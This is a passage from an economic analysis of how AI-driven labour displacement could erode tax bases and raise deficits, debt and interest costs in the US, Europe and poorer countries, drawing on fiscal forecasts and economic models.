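About three-quarters of federal revenue comes from labour, according to *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026). This counts all payroll taxes and about four-fifths of individual income taxes; the other fifth comes from business and investment income. But the four-fifths includes tax on retirement income, which continues when someone loses their job to AI, so the share of revenue at immediate risk is somewhat smaller.

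In the same forecast, wages and salaries are 42 percent of GDP and domestic corporate profits are 11.1 percent. Payroll taxes therefore bring in almost 14 cents per dollar of wages, while corporate tax brings in less than 12 cents per dollar of profit. Adding four-fifths of income tax raises the yield on wages to about 30 cents per dollar, or slightly less if the tax on pensions is excluded. Profits would yield 27 cents per dollar if all the remaining income tax came from corporate shareholders, but much of it comes from partnerships, interest and rent, so the actual yield is lower. The running example's rates of 30 percent on wages and 20 percent on profits are therefore reasonable averages.

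### Why a dollar of profit yields less

On paper, profit can be taxed more heavily than wages. A company pays 21 percent federal tax on its profit, and a shareholder in the top bracket pays up to 23.8 percent on the dividend, for a combined tax of up to about 40 percent of the original profit. An unmarried employee earning $100,000 owes roughly $13,000 in federal income tax, and the employee and employer together pay $15,300 in payroll taxes, for a total of about 28 percent of the salary.

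Most profit yields much less than $40 per $100, because it does not go through both steps in the same year.

| What a company does with $100 of profit | Federal tax that year |
|---|---|
| Pays it as a dividend to a shareholder in the top bracket | $39.80 |
| Pays it as a dividend to a retirement account | $21 |
| Keeps it in the bank | $21 |
| Spends it on equipment it can deduct at once | $0 |

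Profit that a company keeps tends to raise its share price, but shareholders owe no tax on the gain until they sell. If they hold the shares until they die, their heirs never pay income tax on that gain. Pension funds, charities and foreign investors also own many American shares and pay little or no US tax on their gains.

The deduction for equipment matters most during an investment boom. A tax law passed in 2025 lets companies deduct more of certain investments immediately. Corporate tax receipts then fell by 30 percent in the first eight months of fiscal 2026, although corporate income rose (Congressional Budget Office, *Monthly Budget Review*, 2026). After nine months, receipts were down $86 billion, or 24 percent (The Fiscal Times, *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026*, 2026).

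Many states start from the federal definition of profit, so they lose revenue too. Illinois collected 18.9 percent less corporate tax in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, and Capitol Fax's *Big Beautiful Bill appears to be undermining state's corporate tax forecast* (2025) links the drop to the federal law.

Immediate deduction mostly delays tax. A company that deducts the full cost of a $10 million server this year can't deduct any of it later. But if the company buys more servers every year, it can keep postponing the tax. Korinek and Lockwood imagine AI companies that run themselves and reinvest nearly everything, leaving little taxable profit. They call this hypothetical, but a milder version is already visible in the corporate tax figures.

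Companies can also report profits abroad. A software firm can assign its code to a subsidiary in a low-tax country, and the subsidiary then charges the rest of the group for using it. An AI model is easier to move this way than a factory. US corporate tax revenue began to decline well before AI. It fell from 3.5 percent of GDP in 1962 to an estimated 1.2 percent in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The FY2027 President's Budget in Historical Context*.

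### California's windfall from share prices

Taxes on share price gains can make up for some of the lost revenue. In the running example, employers' after-tax profit rises by $168 billion a year. If investors expected this increase to last and valued it at 20 times its annual amount, the employers' shares would gain about $3.4 trillion. Suppose a third of the shares are in taxable accounts, and their owners sell a tenth of them in the first year and pay 20 percent tax on the gain. The government would collect about $22 billion, nearly half of the $48 billion shortfall. However, it can tax each gain only once, while it loses the wage tax every year.

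California comes closest to a real test of what happens to tax revenue when income moves from wages to profits. It taxes capital gains at the same rates as wages, and its richest 1 percent pay nearly half of its income tax, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Budget Weak, Despite $11B AI Boom* (2025). Many people who profit from AI also live there. The state's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst's Office reported in *The 2026-27 Budget* (2026) that income tax revenue had grown by nearly 50 percent in three years and total tax revenue by more than 30 percent. The state estimated in May that its taxpayers had realised $287 billion in capital gains in 2025, or 8 percent of personal income, a share reached in only three periods in the past 30 years.

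Some of the windfall counts as tax on wages, because large technology companies pay staff partly in shares, which the state taxes as salary. This stock pay produced about 10 percent of the income tax California employers withheld in 2025, even as the number of technology jobs declined, according to CalMatters' *California tax revenue getting a boost from AI boom* (2026). Revenue from wage tax can therefore rise while employment falls, as long as share prices keep rising.

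In November, *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026), from California's Legislative Analyst's Office, described the stock market boom as an apparent speculative bubble. If share prices crashed during 2027, the office expects annual deficits of more than $30 billion, too large for the state's reserves to cover. Even without a crash, the deficit could reach $15 billion a year by 2028–29. *Becerra faces $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* (Yu, 2026) reports that to close that gap, California would essentially have to undo every expansion of services since 2019–20 or introduce a tax larger than its current extra tax on top earners. Major stock market downturns have cut the state's income tax revenue by 30 percent over several years, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *California Economy and Taxes* (2026).

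A crash caused by disappointment with AI would leave most people's wages intact. But in a slump like the one in the Citrini essay, California would lose its tax revenue from capital gains and much of its revenue from wages at the same time.

Federal figures show a similar but weaker pattern. In the first eight months of fiscal 2026, taxes withheld from pay rose by 4 percent, while taxes people paid directly, including those on investment gains, rose by 9 percent. Individual and payroll taxes together came in above the February forecast, according to *12-Month Rolling Deficit is $1.9 Trillion in July 2026* (2026) by CRFB, a group that monitors the federal budget. So far, AI has not visibly reduced federal tax revenue from wages.

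### Pensions and health insurance

Payroll taxes pay for specific programmes. In the United States, 12.4 percent of wages goes to Social Security, the public pension system, and 2.9 percent to Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people. In the running example, Social Security loses about $37 billion and Medicare about $9 billion. The $42 billion in tax on employers' profits goes to the general budget, so neither programme receives any of it unless Congress decides otherwise.

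These programmes would therefore face financial trouble long before total federal revenue stopped growing. In the February forecast, payroll tax revenue rises by $71 billion in 2027. Automating about 4.6 million jobs like those in the example would cancel that increase. Stopping growth in total federal revenue would take more than twice as many.

Social Security is less exposed to layoffs among the highest earners, because its tax applied only to the first $184,500 of pay in 2026. If AI replaced a lawyer earning $400,000, the programme would lose no more revenue than if AI replaced one earning $184,500. Most of the lost tax revenue would be income tax.

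Such contributions make up an even larger share of tax revenue in Germany and France, as the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025) shows. The table gives shares of each country's total tax revenue in 2023, including state and local taxes. VAT (value added tax) is a general tax on consumer spending.

| | Social contributions | Personal income tax | Corporate tax | VAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
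| Germany | 38.4% | 26.4% | 6.0% | 18.5% |
| France | 33.2% | 21.5% | 5.4% | 16.6% |
| United States | 23.5% | 40.0% | 8.6% | 0% |
| Denmark | 0.2% | 57.2% | 8.4% | 20.8% |
| Ireland | 15.6% | 31.1% | 21.5% | 18.2% |
| OECD average | 25.5% | 23.7% | 11.9% | 20.5% |

Denmark also taxes workers heavily, but it funds pensions and health care mostly from general taxation, so it could spend higher profit tax receipts on both without first changing how they are funded. Germany's health insurers would have to raise contribution rates or ask the federal government for money. Higher contributions would make workers more expensive compared with AI.

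### Cities after factory jobs disappeared

Almost every US state and most cities must balance their operating budgets. When their revenue falls, they have to cut spending or raise taxes while residents are already losing income.

The trade shock that followed China's rise as an exporter shows how this can happen. *Trade Shocks and the Provision of Local Public Goods* (Feler and Senses, 2017) compared 722 US local labour markets whose industries faced more or less Chinese competition between 1990 and 2007. To exclude import growth that came from American demand, it used the growth of Chinese exports to other rich countries. The table shows how an area changed over a decade, relative to others, for each extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker.

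| Outcome | Relative change |
|---|---|
| Average household income | −1.5% |
| Median home value | −5.4% |
| Revenue the area raised itself | −2.9% |
| Total local revenue, including grants | −1.9% |
| Spending on welfare | −7.7% |
| Spending on public housing | −6.8% |
| Spending on education | −0.9% |
| Property crime | +3.5% |

Home values matter because property taxes provide about 80 percent of local tax revenue. State and federal grants did not rise to fill the gap, and they fell when the rest of the state was also losing jobs. Wages fell by $549 a year per working-age adult, while benefits and other public payments to residents rose by only $17. Wang, Spreen and Yang (2022), in *A Replication of "Trade Shocks and the Provision of Local Public Goods"*, found the results generally robust.

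Feler and Senses also estimate that a 1 percent fall in household income reduces local revenue by 1.3 percent. If AI reduced incomes in a city with many accountants and programmers by 5 percent relative to other places, the city would eventually have about 6.5 percent less revenue than it otherwise would.

The comparison is inexact because a factory that loses to Chinese competitors closes, whereas a bank that automates its back office stays in business and may become more profitable. But cities rarely tax profits, and a bank with fewer staff needs less office space, which lowers the value of taxable office property too. Cities get some warning because assessed home values lag behind market prices. Officials can also raise tax rates to recover part of the loss.

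### Countries that buy AI from abroad

It is uncertain whether American AI suppliers will report their profits in the United States. Most other countries can expect to collect very little tax from AI suppliers, because the leading ones are American or Chinese. When a German company buys AI services, for example, it deducts the bill from its taxable profit, and the supplier pays tax on that income in another country.

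Germany also loses more when a job disappears. Taxes and social contributions took 49.3 percent of the cost of employing an average single worker in Germany in 2025, compared with 47.2 percent in France and an OECD average of 35.1 percent, according to The Corner's *Spaniards allocate 41.4% of gross salary to taxes and contributions*. Suppose a German employer stops spending €100 on labour, pays €30 to an American AI company and keeps €70 as profit, taxed at about 30 percent. The government loses €49 and recovers €21, for a net loss of €28. In the running example, the net loss is $16 per $100.

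VAT gives European governments some protection. It applies to what consumers buy, whether people or machines produced it, so revenue holds up as long as people keep spending. The US federal government has no such tax, although most states have sales taxes.

Ireland could gain if AI companies report their profits there, as many American technology companies already do. But more than a fifth of its tax revenue comes from corporate tax, much of it from a few multinationals that could move their profits elsewhere.

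Countries that export the work AI replaces are in the worst position. If an American bank ends its contract with an Indian call centre to use AI instead, India loses the tax on the workers' wages and on the call centre's profit. The bank's savings add to its profit in the United States, where India cannot tax them.

### Would economic growth protect the tax base?

Long (2026), in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, argues that fears for the tax base are overblown. Writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, Long expects most displaced workers to find new occupations, as in earlier waves of technology. Long also calculates how far the labour share would have to fall before tax revenue did. The calculation amounts to:

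revenue = GDP × (usual revenue share of GDP − tax rate on labour × fall in labour share)

The usual revenue share and the tax rate on labour are both about 17 percent. If the labour share starts at 57 percent and GDP grows at its average pace since 2004, the labour share would have to fall to about 52 percent within a year, or to about 21 percent within ten years, to reduce revenue below its starting level. Long considers such a collapse close to implausible.

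Long's benchmark is weak because it does not account for growth in government costs. The Congressional Budget Office expects federal spending to rise by 53 percent between 2026 and 2036. If revenue stayed at its 2026 level, Long's measure would show no erosion of the tax base, but that revenue would cover less than half of spending in 2036.

At Long's 17 percent rate, each percentage-point fall in the labour share of GDP would cost about $56 billion a year in tax revenue in a $33 trillion economy. That rate appears to cover only income tax. At the running example's 30 percent rate, which includes payroll taxes, the cost would be about $99 billion.

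However, the calculation also leaves out the tax on the profits that replace wages. If the government recovers 20 cents of every 30 it loses, the net loss falls to about $33 billion for each percentage point drop in the labour share. By Long's test, the labour share would then have to drop by about seven points in a year, rather than five, before revenue fell. Correcting both omissions strengthens Long's case on total revenue, but not on payroll-funded programmes.

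Historical data also support Long. Federal revenue was 17.2 percent of GDP in 2025, close to its average of 17.3 percent since 1976, although the labour share had fallen to near its record low. Above-average individual income tax revenue made up for weaker payroll and corporate tax revenue. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, adds that labour income in dollars need not fall as the capital share rises if output grows fast enough, and that most countries already tax capital. Korinek and Lockwood want to rely more on consumption taxes as labour income declines.

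Official forecasts do not show how a large shift from wages to profits would affect tax revenue. The Congressional Budget Office's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential Effects on the Economy* (2024) does not state whether AI would raise or lower federal revenue. The office's 2026 outlook projects that wages will stay at about 42 percent of GDP until 2036, so it assumes no such shift.

Long's calculation depends most on the assumption that GDP grows steadily. In Fornaro and Wolf's slump scenario, the labour share falls by three percentage points and output falls by 7 percent. At $33 billion per point, the shift from wages to profits would cost the US government about $100 billion a year. If revenue fell in line with output, the drop in output would cost about $390 billion. In their full-employment scenario, output rises by 10 percent, and the added revenue would more than offset the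 loss from the same shift.

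## Government spending, deficits and debt

Layoffs reduce tax revenue and raise public spending. In the running example, the government collects $30 billion to $48 billion less tax and pays out $45 billion in unemployment benefits, so its deficit grows by $75 billion to $93 billion. The lower figure applies if AI suppliers report all their revenue as profit in the United States, and the higher one if they report none. Weaker spending could reduce tax revenue by another $12 billion, as calculated earlier, which would bring the increase in the deficit to as much as $105 billion.

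That would make the $1.99 trillion federal deficit roughly 4 to 5 percent larger, an amount the government could easily borrow. The benefits run out in the second year, which shrinks the deficit but leaves the workers worse off. If employers instead automated another three million jobs every year and nobody found new work, the deficit in the fifth year would be $195 billion to $285 billion larger than without automation, even though only the latest group would still receive benefits.

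### Benefits, health insurance and early pensions

Spending on unemployment benefits rises first. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that the US programme already exists and pays whatever the cause of the layoff, so nobody has to prove that AI caused it. But the programme excludes some groups, such as many gig workers, and people who need to learn a new occupation may take much longer to find work than the usual 26 weeks of benefits.

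The cap on weekly unemployment benefits matters most for well-paid office workers. California pays at most $450 a week, or $11,700 over 26 weeks. Florida pays at most $275 a week, for 12 weeks when unemployment is low, or $3,300 in total. Workers in either state would therefore receive less than the $15,000 in the running example.

Each state pays regular unemployment benefits from its own fund, which it finances with a payroll tax on employers. California taxes only the first $7,000 of each worker's annual pay, so its fund collects little more for a programmer than for a part-time cashier. A fund that runs out of money can borrow from the federal government to keep paying benefits. But if the state doesn't repay the loan within about two years, its employers owe extra federal tax, starting at $21 a year per worker and usually rising by $21 each year. A wave of layoffs can therefore make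 the remaining workers more expensive to employ. California borrowed about $20 billion during the pandemic and still owed it years later. Several states shortened their benefits after the 2008 recession.

In severe recessions, Congress has usually paid for extra weeks of benefits. Extending benefits from six months to a year in the running example would cost another $45 billion, bringing the total increase in the deficit to between $120 billion and $138 billion. Some of that money would come back as tax on the extra spending.

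Many displaced workers would also lose health insurance, which most working-age Americans get through an employer. Some could join Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, and others could buy a subsidised private policy. Dynan and colleagues expect a large fall in employment to increase pressure on Congress to expand public insurance. Spending on food aid would rise too. A household that still has one salary may earn too much to qualify for Medicaid or food aid. These costs could therefore rise more when restaurant staff lose their jobs in the second round than when the office workers lose theirs.

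Some older workers would retire. Americans can claim a Social Security pension from the age of 62, but claiming before 67 cuts their monthly payment by up to 30 percent for life. Early claims therefore add a lot to the programme's spending at first but much less over the claimants' lifetimes. Younger workers who spend years without a job earn smaller pensions, which saves public money later but leaves them poorer in old age.

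Unemployment insurance stops when someone takes a new job, even at much lower pay. Wage insurance would replace part of the lost pay. A federal programme for people who lost their jobs to foreign trade used to pay workers aged 50 and over half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, but its authorisation lapsed in 2022. If all the workers in the running example found jobs paying $75,000, the same formula without an age limit would cost $12,500 a year per worker, or $37.5 billion a year in total. Studies cited by Dynan and colleagues found that the old programme increased employment but made little difference to long-run earnings.

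### How debt grows relative to GDP

Economists usually measure public debt relative to GDP, because a larger economy produces more tax revenue to pay the interest. Over one year, the ratio changes by approximately:

change in debt ratio = (interest rate − growth rate) × existing debt ratio + primary deficit

The primary deficit is government spending, excluding interest payments, minus revenue, as a percentage of GDP. The growth rate includes inflation because GDP and debt are both measured in current dollars.

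| | Ordinary year | Slump |
|---|---|---|
| Debt at the start | 100% of GDP | 100% of GDP |
| Interest rate | 4% | 4% |
| Growth rate | 4% | 0% |
| Primary deficit | 3% of GDP | 6% of GDP |
| Debt after one year | 103% of GDP | 110% of GDP |

In the ordinary year, interest adds 4 percent to the debt, but GDP also grows by 4 percent, so only the primary deficit raises the debt-to-GDP ratio. In the slump, the ratio rises by seven points more than in the ordinary year, three from the larger deficit and four from lost GDP growth.

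In the running example, the debt-to-GDP ratio rises in the same two ways. The deficit grows by up to 0.3 percent of GDP, and if half of the AI suppliers' revenue is saved or goes abroad, GDP is about 0.15 percent lower. With debt near 100 percent of GDP, the ratio ends the year almost half a percentage point higher than it otherwise would.

The slump that Fornaro and Wolf describe would raise the debt ratio far more. A 7 percent fall in output would by itself raise debt from 100 percent of GDP to about 107.5 percent. The loss of roughly $490 billion in annual revenue, estimated in the previous section, would then add about 1.6 percentage points every year, before any extra spending on displaced workers.

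The United States already has a large deficit. In February 2026, the Congressional Budget Office forecast a deficit of 5.8 percent of GDP for the year, made up of 3.2 percent in interest and a primary deficit of 2.6 percent. It expected federal debt held by the public to rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 120 percent in 2036. That is about 1.9 points a year, a little less than the primary deficit, so in the forecast economic growth lowers the debt ratio about as much as interest raises it.

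The effects of interest and growth on the debt ratio may not cancel out for much longer. CBO forecasts real growth of 1.8 percent and inflation of 2 percent for 2031 to 2036, or nominal growth of about 3.8 percent. It expects ten-year government bonds to pay 4.4 percent, and the average interest rate on the debt moves towards that rate as older, lower-rate debt matures.

CBO also publishes estimates of how sensitive the budget is to small forecasting errors. It changes its assumptions about productivity growth, labour force growth, interest rates and inflation one at a time, each by 0.1 percentage points. According to CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* (2026), each change would add between $166 billion and $379 billion to projected ten-year deficits of $24.4 trillion. In the 2024 edition, CBO explained that the effects are roughly symmetrical, so a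 small improvement in productivity growth would reduce deficits by about as much as an equal shortfall would increase them.

CRFB's *1% Higher Interest Rates Add $3.5 Trillion in Debt* estimates that interest rates one percentage point above CBO's forecast would raise debt to almost 128 percent of GDP by 2036, instead of 120 percent. In October, CBO put the cost of rates 1.5 points higher at $6 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Congressional Budget Office Puts Higher-Rate Deficit Cost at $6 Trillion* (2026). None of these estimates covers mass displacement, which would change employment, productivity and interest rates together.

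### Thirty years of faster growth

Dynan and colleagues examine four ways AI could affect the federal budget over the next thirty years if Congress made no major policy changes. They start from CBO's long-term forecast, in which debt reaches 175 percent of GDP, and add faster growth in total factor productivity (output relative to the combined amount of labour and equipment used). CBO expects this productivity to grow by an average of 1.1 percent a year in the business sector, including a small boost from AI.

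| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Workers without jobs because of AI | Who gets the extra income | GDP after 30 years, compared with forecast | Debt after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO's forecast | None | None | No extra income | No change | 175% of GDP |
| 1. Shared gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | +16% | 136% |
| 2. Unequal gains | 0.5 points | None | Richest fifth | +16% | 126% |
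| 3. Job losses | 0.5 points | 2% of the labour force | Richest fifth | +16% | About 126% |
| 4. Gains only to capital | 1 point | 6% of the labour force | Owners in the richest fifth | +35% | 126% |

Dynan and colleagues estimate these effects by adjusting CBO's newest forecast, using its earlier calculations of how faster growth changes interest rates, tax revenue and each type of spending. In the first scenario, debt ends up 39 points lower. Of those points, 30 come from government spending growing more slowly than GDP. Another 7 come from growth shrinking existing debt relative to GDP, after allowing for higher interest rates, and only 2 come from revenue growing faster than GDP.

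Spending grows more slowly than GDP for several reasons. Once people retire, their Social Security pensions rise only with prices, so they don't share in productivity gains. Higher incomes make fewer people eligible for Medicaid. Dynan and colleagues also assume that spending on areas such as defence, research and transport rises with inflation for the first ten years, then gradually moves to growing in line with GDP. By 2056 it makes up only 4.5 percent of GDP, compared with 6.1 percent in 2025.

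Dynan and colleagues warn that much of this improvement may be illusory. Neither revenue nor spending outside the largest benefit programmes has shown a long-term trend relative to GDP, because Congress has repeatedly adjusted taxes and budgets. If Congress kept all non-interest spending in line with GDP, only about 9 of the 39 points of improvement would remain. A richer country could choose to let public services shrink relative to private spending, but past behaviour gives little reason to expect it.

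In the second scenario, the richest fifth of households receive all the gains from the extra growth, and this greater inequality improves the budget. These households pay an average of 25.9 percent of their income in federal tax, compared with 20.6 percent for all households, so the government collects more. Debt ends up 10 points lower than in the first scenario.

The fourth scenario has twice as much extra growth as the second but no larger fall in debt, because all the extra income goes to capital and the government taxes profits more lightly than wages. Dynan and colleagues estimate a tax rate of 10 percent on the income from new investments that only just cover their cost of finance. For existing assets and unusually high profits, they combine the 21 percent corporate tax with a 9 percent tax on shareholders:

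1 − (1 − 0.21) × (1 − 0.09) = 28 percent

The average of 10 and 28 percent is 19 percent, which they lower to 15 percent to allow for tax evasion. If the extra income instead went to the richest fifth, as both labour and capital income, and was taxed at their usual 25.9 percent, debt would fall by 94 points, to 81 percent of GDP. The lower tax rate on capital therefore costs the government 45 percent of GDP over thirty years. The exact figure depends on rough assumptions about where AI profits arise, but growth alone may do little for the budget if the government taxes the resulting income lightly.

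None of the four scenarios includes a sudden slump. In the third, three million people are out of work because of AI, the same number as in the running example, but the job losses build up over a decade. GDP doesn't fall, because Dynan and colleagues assume other people work more or become more skilled. In the fourth, extra equipment replaces the lost labour. The third scenario also leaves out extra food aid and health spending for people without jobs. Dynan and colleagues acknowledge that shifting income to people who save a lot could leave demand too low, but they don't estimate how that would affect the budget.

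This omission matters because, under the debt equation, two years like the slump in the earlier table would raise debt by about 14 points more than two ordinary years would. That would cancel more than a third of the 39-point improvement. These results are therefore better evidence about a gradual transition than about a fast one.

Estimates for the next decade are more modest. *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget?* (Gaudette and Moller, 2026) combines CBO's sensitivity estimates with a productivity forecast from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a university research group, and finds that AI could reduce federal debt by about $435 billion by 2035. That is small compared with ten-year deficits of $24.4 trillion. The paper also cites an estimate by the Budget Lab at Yale, based on a survey of experts, that AI could reduce the annual deficit by 1.6 percent of GDP by 2035. Even with healthy productivity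 growth, that gain would fall by half, to 0.8 percent, after counting people who leave the labour force and some public spending on displaced workers.

### Interest rates may rise before revenue does

The prospect of faster growth can raise a government's interest bill years before it raises tax revenue. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, start from the idea that people who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now. Some will want to borrow against their future income. Interest rates then have to rise until enough people are willing to lend. A standard formula for the real interest rate is:

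real interest rate = impatience + preference for steady spending × expected growth in consumption

Impatience is the return people would demand for waiting even if they expected no growth. If impatience is 1 percent, the preference for steady spending is 1 and people expect consumption to grow by 2 percent a year, the real interest rate is 3 percent (1 + 1 × 2). The rate on a loan depends on the growth people expect during its life. If people come to expect growth of 5 percent a year starting ten years from now, the rate on a one-year loan stays at 3 percent, but the rate on a 30-year loan immediately rises to about 5 percent, the average of ten years at 3 percent and twenty at 6 percent. A government that sells long-term bonds therefore pays more well before the growth arrives. Chow and colleagues argue that fear of human extinction would also raise rates, because people would see less point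 in saving.

Because real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low at the time, Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or financial markets were badly underestimating it. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth takes different forms. Growth that brings new products, such as life-extending treatments, might encourage people to save so they can afford them later.

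Mass displacement could also push interest rates down. Workers who fear for their jobs save more, and owners save much of the income they gain. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, the real interest rate has to fall from 5.5 to about 4.7 percent to keep everyone employed. Whether AI makes government borrowing more expensive therefore depends on how much people invest and borrow because they expect growth, and how much workers and owners save.

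So far, government borrowing costs have risen. Dabla-Norris and Valdes (2026) report in the IMF article *Rising Sovereign Yields Raise the Fiscal Stakes* that the average interest rate on ten-year government bonds from the G7, a group of seven large rich countries, rose by more than one percentage point between February and September 2026, to its highest level in nearly two decades. They list expected growth from AI among the causes, along with an oil price shock, persistent inflation, strong investment and heavy public borrowing. Because these causes overlap, we can't tell from the rise how much growth investors expect from AI.

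Suppose a government owes 100 percent of GDP and has to refinance 30 percent of its debt within a year. If interest rates rise by one point, its annual interest bill grows by 0.3 percent of GDP once that debt is refinanced. In an economy the size of the United States, that is about $100 billion, more than the $75 billion to $93 billion added to the deficit in the running example. The increase approaches 1 percent of GDP as the rest of the debt matures and is refinanced at the higher rate.

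If AI then raises growth by one percentage point, the interest and growth terms in the debt equation cancel again. Until growth rises, the government pays the higher rate without the extra revenue. Dynan and colleagues assume that interest rates rise by about as much as productivity growth. If rates did not rise at all, debt in their first scenario would be a further 12 points lower after thirty years.

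AI may also disappoint after governments have paid these higher rates. In *IMF chief urges countries to do more to curb debt and regulate AI*, Kurtenbach (2026) reports that the IMF's head, Kristalina Georgieva, warned in a speech of a lag between heavy AI investment and its benefits. In its April 2026 *Fiscal Monitor*, a regular report on public finances, the IMF estimated that global debt could reach 117 percent of GDP three years ahead in a bad outcome. A 20 percent fall in US share prices, caused by lower valuations of AI companies, would add 2.4 percentage points to that estimate if it disrupted financial markets worldwide.

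### How much room governments have

Governments would enter an AI slump with far more debt than they had before the 2008 financial crisis. Global public debt was nearly 94 percent of GDP in 2025, and Dabla-Norris and Valdes expect it to exceed 100 percent by 2030, a level last reached just after the Second World War. They put the global primary deficit at about 3.3 percent of GDP in 2026. Governments would have to cut it to around 2.6 percent to stop debt from rising relative to GDP that year, and make a further cut of similar size in later years.

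A primary deficit of 2.6 percent can keep debt stable only because the world economy is still growing faster than the average interest rate on public debt. But AsiaOne's *IMF dials up calls for urgent fiscal consolidation* (2026) reports that interest rates now exceed expected nominal growth in some countries. In those countries, debt rises relative to GDP even if the government balances its budget before interest.

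In April the IMF projected that US gross debt, a broader measure than the one CBO uses, would reach 142 percent of GDP by 2031. It noted that the country was running a deficit of 7 to 8 percent of GDP while its economy was near full capacity. Governments normally borrow less when most people have jobs, which makes it easier to borrow more when people lose their jobs. Dabla-Norris and Valdes expect US interest payments to reach 5.7 percent of GDP in 2031, about twice their level before the pandemic and roughly as much as the country will spend on Social Security. AsiaOne gives a figure of 5.3 percent.

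Rising rates also increase governments' interest costs faster than they used to, because governments have issued more short-term debt. The share of debt due within a year is approaching 30 percent across the G7 and Spain. Short-term debt would help in a slump if interest rates fell. In the earlier slump example, refinancing 30 percent of the debt at 2 percent instead of 4 would reduce the annual interest bill by 0.6 percent of GDP. But if energy prices kept inflation high, central banks might be unable to cut rates that far.

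The IMF's current advice leaves little room for new permanent spending. In October, Rodrigo Valdes, the head of its fiscal department, said there was "no general need for additional fiscal support" and that any help should be limited, targeted and temporary (IMF, 2026). He was responding mainly to higher energy prices, and mass unemployment would strengthen the case for support.

Lenders do not stop lending at any fixed debt ratio. A country that borrows in its own currency, such as the United States, can always create the money to repay its bonds, though at the risk of inflation. Euro area members cannot do this on their own. The United States could therefore probably finance several years of benefits for displaced workers, even at today's debt level. Paying those benefits for decades would be much harder if profits replaced wages and the government continued to tax profits lightly.

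Poorer countries have less room in their budgets. Interest already takes more than 15 percent of tax revenue in low-income countries, up from around 9 percent between 2011 and 2019. The IMF found that when a larger supply of US government bonds pushes up American interest rates, foreign rates rise almost as much. A country that loses call-centre work to AI could therefore also face higher interest costs if the United States borrows to support its own displaced workers.

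## Simulations and stress tests that combine the channels

A government that borrows to support displaced workers also helps the shops where they spend and the banks they owe. If it cuts its budget instead, the shops and banks lose more. Some economists therefore build models that include several of these groups.

### Feedback, timing and thresholds

In the running example, each $100 fall in spending causes a further $25 fall, because people who lose income buy less. Suppose, using invented figures, that each $100 fall also leads banks to lend less, which removes another $15 of spending, and leads cities and states to cut their budgets by $20. Estimated one at a time, the three effects would add $33 billion, $17 billion and $25 billion to the initial $99 billion fall, for a total of about $174 billion. If all three operate together, each $100 fall leads to a further $60, and the total comes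 to almost $250 billion. The combined total is higher because each effect adds to the others. For example, a builder who loses a bank loan lays off staff, who then buy less and pay less tax.

If the further cuts came to $90 per $100, the total would approach $1 trillion. At $100 or more, each round would be at least as large as the last, and the fall would continue until something outside the loop stopped it. Modelling each effect alone makes such a threshold hard to see.

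Timing also matters, and a model that moves forward a year at a time cannot capture it. Tax revenue falls in the first month without a job, benefits typically end after six months, and the household described earlier defaults in the eleventh month. If most people find work within five months, few defaults occur.

Every added link also needs a number, and some of these numbers are little more than guesses.

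### What each kind of model leaves out

| Kind of model | What it is good at | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Growth models with tasks | Output and wages after the economy has adjusted | Unsold goods, unpaid debts and the time adjustment takes |
| Overlapping-generations models | Whether the young save enough to equip later workers | Anything that happens within a few years |
| Models with many kinds of household | How savings, debt and ownership change the response to a lost wage | Bank failures and panics |
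| Job-search models | Hiring, layoffs and time spent out of work | Customers' spending and household debt |
| System dynamics | Whether a loop grows or fades | Differences between people, and often prices |
| Agent-based simulation | How thousands of different households or firms interact | Plans and expectations, because people follow fixed rules |

There are exceptions. Fornaro and Wolf's model divides work into tasks and also allows demand to fall short. The AI Layoff Trap covers a single market, and Bayraktar's model includes many kinds of household but does not allow demand to fall short.

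A system dynamics model consists of stocks, such as the number of unemployed people, and flows that increase or decrease them. The unemployment formula used earlier, with its separation and job-finding rates, is a very small example. An agent-based simulation instead follows individual households or firms, each with its own wealth and income. Some simulations are "stock-flow consistent", meaning every payment leaves one account and enters another, so money cannot appear or vanish. This rules out accounting mistakes, but the model's rules for how people behave may still be wrong.

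### How far employment could fall

Occhipinti, Hynes and colleagues (2025) built a system dynamics model of Australia in *Generative AI may create a socioeconomic tipping point through labour displacement*. In the model, a moderate rise in AI capital per worker could double labour underuse, which covers unemployed people and those who want more hours, by mid-2050. Disposable income per person would fall by 26 percent (95 percent interval 20.6 to 31.8) and consumption by 21 percent (13.6 to 28.3).

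*In the Shadow of Smith's Invisible Hand* (2024) makes a similar argument. Earlier automation removed routine work, but well-paid professional jobs multiplied and supported spending. Generative AI threatens those jobs, and with them the spending that supports other jobs.

To keep income per person from falling, employers in the model would have to create new jobs at least 10.8 times as fast. Even doubling the rate would be a remarkable success for any government. Beyond a certain amount of AI capital per worker, even high rates of job creation cannot prevent consumption from falling. Occhipinti and colleagues say this tipping point will differ between economies.

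The size of the income loss is questionable. About a tenth of Australia's labour force has been underused in recent years, so doubling that share would affect roughly another tenth, many of whom would lose only some of their hours. That cannot reduce income per person by 26 percent unless pay also falls or much of the profit from AI never reaches households. The result therefore depends heavily on where the income from AI goes. The intervals reflect only variation in the inputs, so they would be just as narrow if the model had left out an important source of demand.

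Wang and Wong (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment*, find a similarly large job loss using a different model. In their job-search model, AI learns from the people who use it at work, which makes them more productive but also easier to replace. Using US data, they find that productivity more than triples and employment falls by 23 percent, with about half of the job loss occurring within five years.

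AI capability in the model changes according to a simple rule:

growth of AI capability = learning rate × share of people employed − rate at which AI's knowledge goes stale

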